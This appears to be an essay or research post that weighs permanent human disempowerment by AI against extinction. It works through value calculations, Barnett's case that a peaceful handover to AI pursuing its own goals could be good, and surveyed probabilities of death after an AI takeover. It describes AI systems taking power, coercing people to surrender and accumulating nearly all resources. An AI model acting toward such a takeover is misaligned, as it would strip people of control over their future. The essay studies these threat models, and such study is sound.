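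If AI systems matter morally, the resources they receive are not lost. But the comparison with aristocrats is weaker on permanence. Aristocrats' descendants could become engineers or prime ministers like anybody else, whereas on Nesov's account people with a small share could never grow to match the AI systems. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality* similarly objects to a scenario in which some humans buy other humans' galaxies and keep them forever. The people left out are rich by 2026 standards, but the essay argues that nobody should accept a permanent underclass as the default.

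A fair share is also hard to define. If every mind had an equal claim, then once there were about 4 × 10¹⁹ AI minds, ten billion people would be entitled to one galaxy in four billion, or ten stars each. But AI systems can copy themselves, and they could reach that number only by using resources that nobody had yet agreed to give them. Counting minds before anyone settled space would give people a much larger share than counting them afterwards.

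## Why some rank disempowerment with extinction and others far below it

Vladimir Nesov expects people to live comfortably on a tiny share of the universe, and he thinks this would be bad enough to justify a long delay in building AGI. Others would be relieved by the same future. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov observes that readers tend to interpret disempowerment as either extinction or a good outcome, partly because many people already feel both powerless and content. Readers can then mistake an argument that AI will not kill everyone for an argument that nothing terrible will happen.

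### The argument for near-equality

Bostrom holds that the kinds of existential catastrophe people survive are "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, because they could destroy similarly enormous amounts of expected value. Applied to AI control, the argument needs three premises:

1. Nearly all the value that humanity could attain lies in the far future.
2. That value will come about only if humans, or successors they would endorse, steer civilisation.
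3. The lives of disempowered humans would be a tiny part of that value.

If all three are true, permanent disempowerment destroys nearly as much value as extinction.

Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life. A billion people living on Earth for a billion years would have 10¹⁸ years of life between them, so people who kept only the Earth would have at most one part in 10¹⁶ of that total.

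Thorstad argues that longtermists overestimate how many people will ever live, partly because preventing one extinction risk does not protect humanity from all the others, according to *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (Mathers, 2025). If humanity would probably die out within ten thousand years anyway, without leaving the Earth, then by living comfortably under AI rule until then it would lose its influence but few future lives.

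Someone who prioritizes people alive today can accept Bostrom's numbers but deny that far-future lives matter so much. On views where value has an upper limit, a modest share of resources may be enough to achieve most of it, so surviving humans could still achieve more than a tiny fraction of the value that was possible.

Matthew Barnett rejects the premise about steering because he thinks an AI civilisation could flourish without human direction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* challenges it more mildly, arguing that aligned AI might make better decisions than people. This argument is compatible with the premise if people would endorse such systems as their successors.

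### What the survivors add

Let A be the value of what AI systems do with the future, and H the value of the disempowered humans' lives. The total value of the future is A if the AI kills everyone and A + H if it spares people. The difference is H, however good or bad the AI civilisation is, provided the AI does the same things with the rest of the universe in both cases.

In a comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, William MacAskill says he thinks AI would settle the stars in almost every future in which it disempowers humanity. Since there will be a long-term future either way, he sees AI safety as being about who should guide it.

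How much H matters depends on whose lives count. The table scores four outcomes, with flourishing under human control set at 100. The scores for people alive now are based on the assumption that each would live another 100 years at full quality if humanity flourished, 100 years at 90% quality in comfortable disempowerment, and 40 years at 10% quality in confinement. The impartial total uses the same qualities of life and Bostrom's estimate for biological humans, with a billion people surviving on Earth for a billion years.

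| Outcome | Impartial total, AI civilisation worth 0 | Impartial total, AI civilisation worth 60 | Value for people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing under human control | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Comfortable disempowerment | About 10⁻¹⁴ | Just over 60 | 90 |
| Confinement | About 10⁻¹⁵ | Just over 60 | 4 |
| Extinction | 0 | 60 | 0 |

On the impartial view, the last three outcomes are nearly tied in both columns. For people alive now, comfortable disempowerment is close to flourishing and confinement is close to extinction. If confined people suffered more than they enjoyed, confinement would rank below extinction on both views.

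Comfortable disempowerment may even be better than the present for people alive now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to build superintelligence if only existing people's interests count. He compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On the table's scale, another 40 years at 80% quality, roughly what many people can expect today, is worth 32. Comfortable disempowerment would nearly triple that. Bostrom thinks this standpoint could be one part of a more plausible ethical view, but does not regard it as the whole of ethics.

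His 2013 paper gives a reason to think present people could lose much more than the table suggests. Minds that ran on computers could live as long as their resources lasted, so the amount of life available to them would be proportional to the resources they controlled. If eight billion people divided four billion galaxies equally, each would get half a galaxy, or about 50 billion stars, compared with about a dozen stars each if they divided a single galaxy. Someone who thinks twice as much life is always worth twice as much must conclude that present people would lose nearly everything in the second case, though most people would probably find a dozen stars plenty.

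Many people care both about those alive now and about the far future. Suppose someone gives weight w to the interests of people now alive and the remaining weight to the impartial total, and expects the AI civilisation to be worth nothing. If comfortable disempowerment scores 90 out of 100 for people now alive, it scores 90w overall, a loss of 100 − 90w, compared with a loss of 100 from extinction. The loss from disempowerment is more than 90% of the loss from extinction only if w is below about 11%, and more than half of it only if w is below about 56%. Adding the two scores treats a point on one scale as equal to a point on the other, which is itself a moral judgement.

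The impartial view and the view based on the interests of people alive now can recommend opposite actions. Suppose an AI offers people comfortable disempowerment if they surrender. If they resist, they have a 10% chance of keeping control, and otherwise the AI kills everyone. Suppose also that keeping control scores 100, extinction scores 0, and an AI civilisation has no value of its own. Resistance then has an expected score of 10 on both views. Surrender scores almost 0 on the impartial view but 90 for people alive now, so only the impartial view recommends resistance.

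### Recovery, and extinction without AI

If disempowerment might not be permanent, the impartial view gives a strong reason to prefer survival to extinction, mainly because the survivors might recover. A one-in-a-million chance of regaining a future worth 100 is worth 0.0001, about ten billion times as much as the comfortable lives in the table.

Hutchinson gives a similar reason for concentrating on extinction. The effects of most attempts to influence the distant future fade within years or centuries, whereas extinction is a clear case of lock-in. The post is mainly about whether a small group of humans might seize power, but the point also applies to AI rule, because its permanence would be less certain than that of extinction.

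The comparison changes if something other than AI causes the extinction. MacAskill thinks that if an engineered pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of advanced technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable. An AI civilisation that had already taken the resources would leave no such chance. If he is right, AI rule over comfortable survivors could be worse for the far future than the pandemic, unless the AI civilisation was itself of considerable value. Bostrom, however, thinks such a species is far from certain to evolve, particularly if the catastrophe also killed the great apes, and notes that it might lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

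A participant in the online debate *Discussion Thread* sees no value in ensuring that future beings exist. On that view, extinction harms only the billions of people who die in it. But the participant gives higher priority to the welfare of the astronomical number of beings who could exist if civilisation continues. A takeover that led to vast numbers of miserable minds would therefore be much worse than an extinction that left no one.

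### Humanity's future as a shared project

One way to rank these outcomes without adding up lives is to use Robert Adams's idea that humanity's future is a shared project to which people owe some loyalty. In the passage Bostrom quotes, the project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, the arts, and particular cultural traditions as history happened to shape them. It also includes people's interest in the lives of their children and grandchildren, and their hope that those descendants will care about their own.

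Bostrom concludes that Adams's view gives us a strong reason to avoid any existential catastrophe, since one would either end the project of humanity's future or drastically limit its development. Disempowerment could leave some parts of that project almost untouched, whereas extinction would stop them all at once.

People under AI rule could still raise families and pass on languages, religions and songs. Poland had no independent state between 1795 and 1918, and Poles wrote some of their most admired literature in those years. Science would be harder to continue, because people would rarely discover anything new. They could still study questions that AI systems had already answered, much as students prove theorems that mathematicians proved long ago. They could work towards a more just society only as far as the AI systems let them. People who still governed the Earth might make a lot of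 progress, while people kept in cells could make none.

Adams compares humanity's history to a person's life, whose shape matters as well as the quality of each moment. Someone placed under permanent guardianship at thirty may have many happy years left but no longer decides the direction of their life. Under comfortable disempowerment, people could similarly live well without deciding humanity's future. On a view like Adams's, this would be much better than extinction but still a grave loss. Storing everyone as data would halt humanity's history until someone revived them.

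The loss would be greater if people could never outgrow their position. In *Levels of Doom*, Nesov says a good future must give biological humans the resources and freedom to become far more capable beings if they choose, with no hard limit on how much they eventually matter. He contrasts this with a world in which AI systems let some people grow more powerful, but only in ornamental roles. If people could never again affect anything outside their own reserve, the human project would lose much of what made it open-ended.

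Adams adds that even visitors from another planet would owe the project respect if they understood it. An AI that understood it might therefore have a duty to leave people room to continue it. It is harder to say whether AI systems could carry on the project themselves. Systems that learned from human writing might develop human science and art much further than people could. People might regard such systems as heirs after raising them and willingly handing over power, but would have less reason to if the systems had taken power by force.

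### Barnett's case for peaceful disempowerment

In a January 2025 discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Barnett used the comparison with heirs to argue that disempowerment could be good. He was defending the comfortable kind, and he has also objected that the conclusion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* fits both a comfortable world and an oppressive one. Most people think it good that children grow up, become independent and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. Barnett thinks the same should hold for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because they may matter morally too. From an impartial point of view, he considers it arbitrary to draw a moral line between biological and silicon minds, and much more plausible to draw one between minds that can feel and minds that cannot.

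His comparison with the aristocracy depends on growth. Industrial growth allowed landowners and manufacturers to be rich at the same time, and trade could similarly benefit both people and AI systems, even if their goals differ.

Another participant, Ian Turner, asked what people would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on these as retirees do. He said the law would protect them, as it now protects each individual from the far greater power of everyone else combined. Turner replied that chimpanzees and dolphins could never have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. He added that if AI systems managed capital better than people, they would eventually own nearly all of it.

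Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth, and that after spending, human wealth grows by 5% a year and AI wealth by 10%. People would own half of the total after about a century and 1% after about two. Yet their own wealth would have grown roughly 15,000-fold by then. The example supports Turner on power and Barnett on comfort, provided that the prices of things people need do not rise faster than their wealth.

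*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) draws a warning from the same history that Barnett uses. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class held almost all the capital in most societies, and it still lost its dominance. British landowners mostly kept their houses and their lives, but Russian nobles lost their estates after 1917, and many were killed or fled abroad. Barnett's argument is explicitly about the peaceful case, so these examples do not refute it, but they make it less safe to assume that a group that loses power will stay comfortable.

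Mowshowitz accepts that handing the future to AI need not be a disaster, but he thinks a good handover would be extremely hard to arrange, and that a good outcome would be especially unlikely if people lost control by accident. He has seen no proposal for a deliberate handover that he expects would both keep humans alive and preserve much of value.

Barnett's appeal to impartiality also implies that an AI civilisation valuable enough to make peaceful disempowerment good would be just as valuable after killing everyone, with only H missing. Barnett avoids this awkward result by requiring the change to be peaceful and lawful. His argument therefore distinguishes disempowerment from extinction almost entirely by the welfare and rights of the people who live through the change, rather than by the value of the far future.

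### Whether people could survive without power

All these comparisons assume that people would survive losing control. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, arguing that people without power might eventually be unable to feed themselves. They would still call gradual disempowerment an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell, because people could no longer direct the economy towards their own ends.

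Past economies and states have committed atrocities, but they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that ran on AI labour could keep working while people starved.

If people owned 1% of all wealth, as in the earlier example, and AI systems bought land as readily as anything else, people could afford about 1% of it. For ten billion people, that would be around 150 square metres each, less than a tenth of the cropland that feeds a person today. With better technology, a plot that size might grow enough food for one person, but only if people could also afford the energy.

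Mowshowitz thinks humans probably would not survive gradual disempowerment for long. Most people would no longer produce enough to justify the resources needed to keep them alive. AI systems would face competition too, so even they might not be able to protect anyone. He compares people to monkeys, which survive because many humans want them to and have the resources to act on that wish.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat extinction as a separate claim that needs its own argument. Showing that humanity had lost its influence would not show that everyone would die, because people live in many different places and circumstances, and some might adapt even to a global disaster. AI systems that cared only slightly about people could also keep the species alive with a very small share of their resources, but only if they could keep those resources. Caring slightly would not be enough if competition steadily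 took resources away from any system that spent them on people.

The dispute matters much more on some views than on others. Suppose that people under AI rule had a 0.1% chance each year of losing the support that kept them alive. Humanity would then survive for about a thousand years on average. People alive at the start, if they lived for about a century, would probably notice little difference from permanent survival. On Adams's view, the project would end after forty generations or so, which would be a terrible loss. On an impartial view, the date would make almost no difference, because the lives of people under AI rule would be a negligible part of the total anyway.

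### How far apart the probabilities are

Several writers give separate probabilities for losing control and for dying. In 2023, Paul Christiano guessed that there was a 22% chance of an AI takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. That figure included 9% for mass death without a takeover and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia. He warned readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure.

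The table compares his guesses with some later ones. Nesov's row follows from his odds of 20% for extinction and 2% for keeping a significant part of the cosmic endowment.

| Estimate | Condition | How likely or widespread death would be |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takes over | About 50% chance that most people die |
| Nesov, 2025 | Humanity fails to keep a significant part of the cosmic endowment | About 20% chance of extinction |
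| Greenblatt, 2025 | Misaligned AI takes over | About 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average |
| MacAskill, 2026 | AI disempowers humanity | Perhaps 20% chance or less that the species is gone by 2100 |
| Levin, 2026 | AI takes over | 89% of people die on average |

Some of the spread in these guesses comes from definitions, because they are about different events. A catastrophe that kills most people may leave hundreds of millions alive. MacAskill's condition also covers peaceful routes that Greenblatt leaves out.

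Much of the remaining gap reflects disagreement about whether AI systems would care about people at all. Christiano said that his probability of survival came mainly from the chance that they would care a small amount. Greenblatt's estimates put that chance at about 85%. A commenter on those estimates would go no higher than 10–15%, and most of that came from the possibility that an AI would keep people for future trade with aliens. The commenter argued that if attempts to make AI care about people had worked well enough to save them, those attempts would probably have prevented the takeover too. That seems too strong, because training could leave an AI with some regard for human lives but very little for human authority.

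Other estimates combine extinction with other outcomes, so they don't show how likely people are to die. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone, and says that most of the expected loss of value does not come from extinction. David Duvenaud gave a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100 in his 2025 interview with Wiblin, which defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values.

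Greenblatt thinks raising the chance of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% probably should not change what anyone does. Levin agrees that the difference hardly matters on most worldviews, though he expects far more deaths. Christiano said the difference mattered, but not very much for his own priorities. These views fit the impartial column of the table of outcomes, where a takeover loses nearly the same amount whether or not people survive it. Preventing a takeover also prevents the deaths it would cause, so people who care mostly about those alive now will often want the same precautions.

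The two sides give different priority to measures that would help only if prevention failed. The average death tolls that Greenblatt and Levin estimate differ by about three billion, out of eight billion people alive. Training AI systems to spare people if they ever took over could save many of those lives. But on the impartial view, it would add almost no value to the future unless the survivors had some chance of regaining control.
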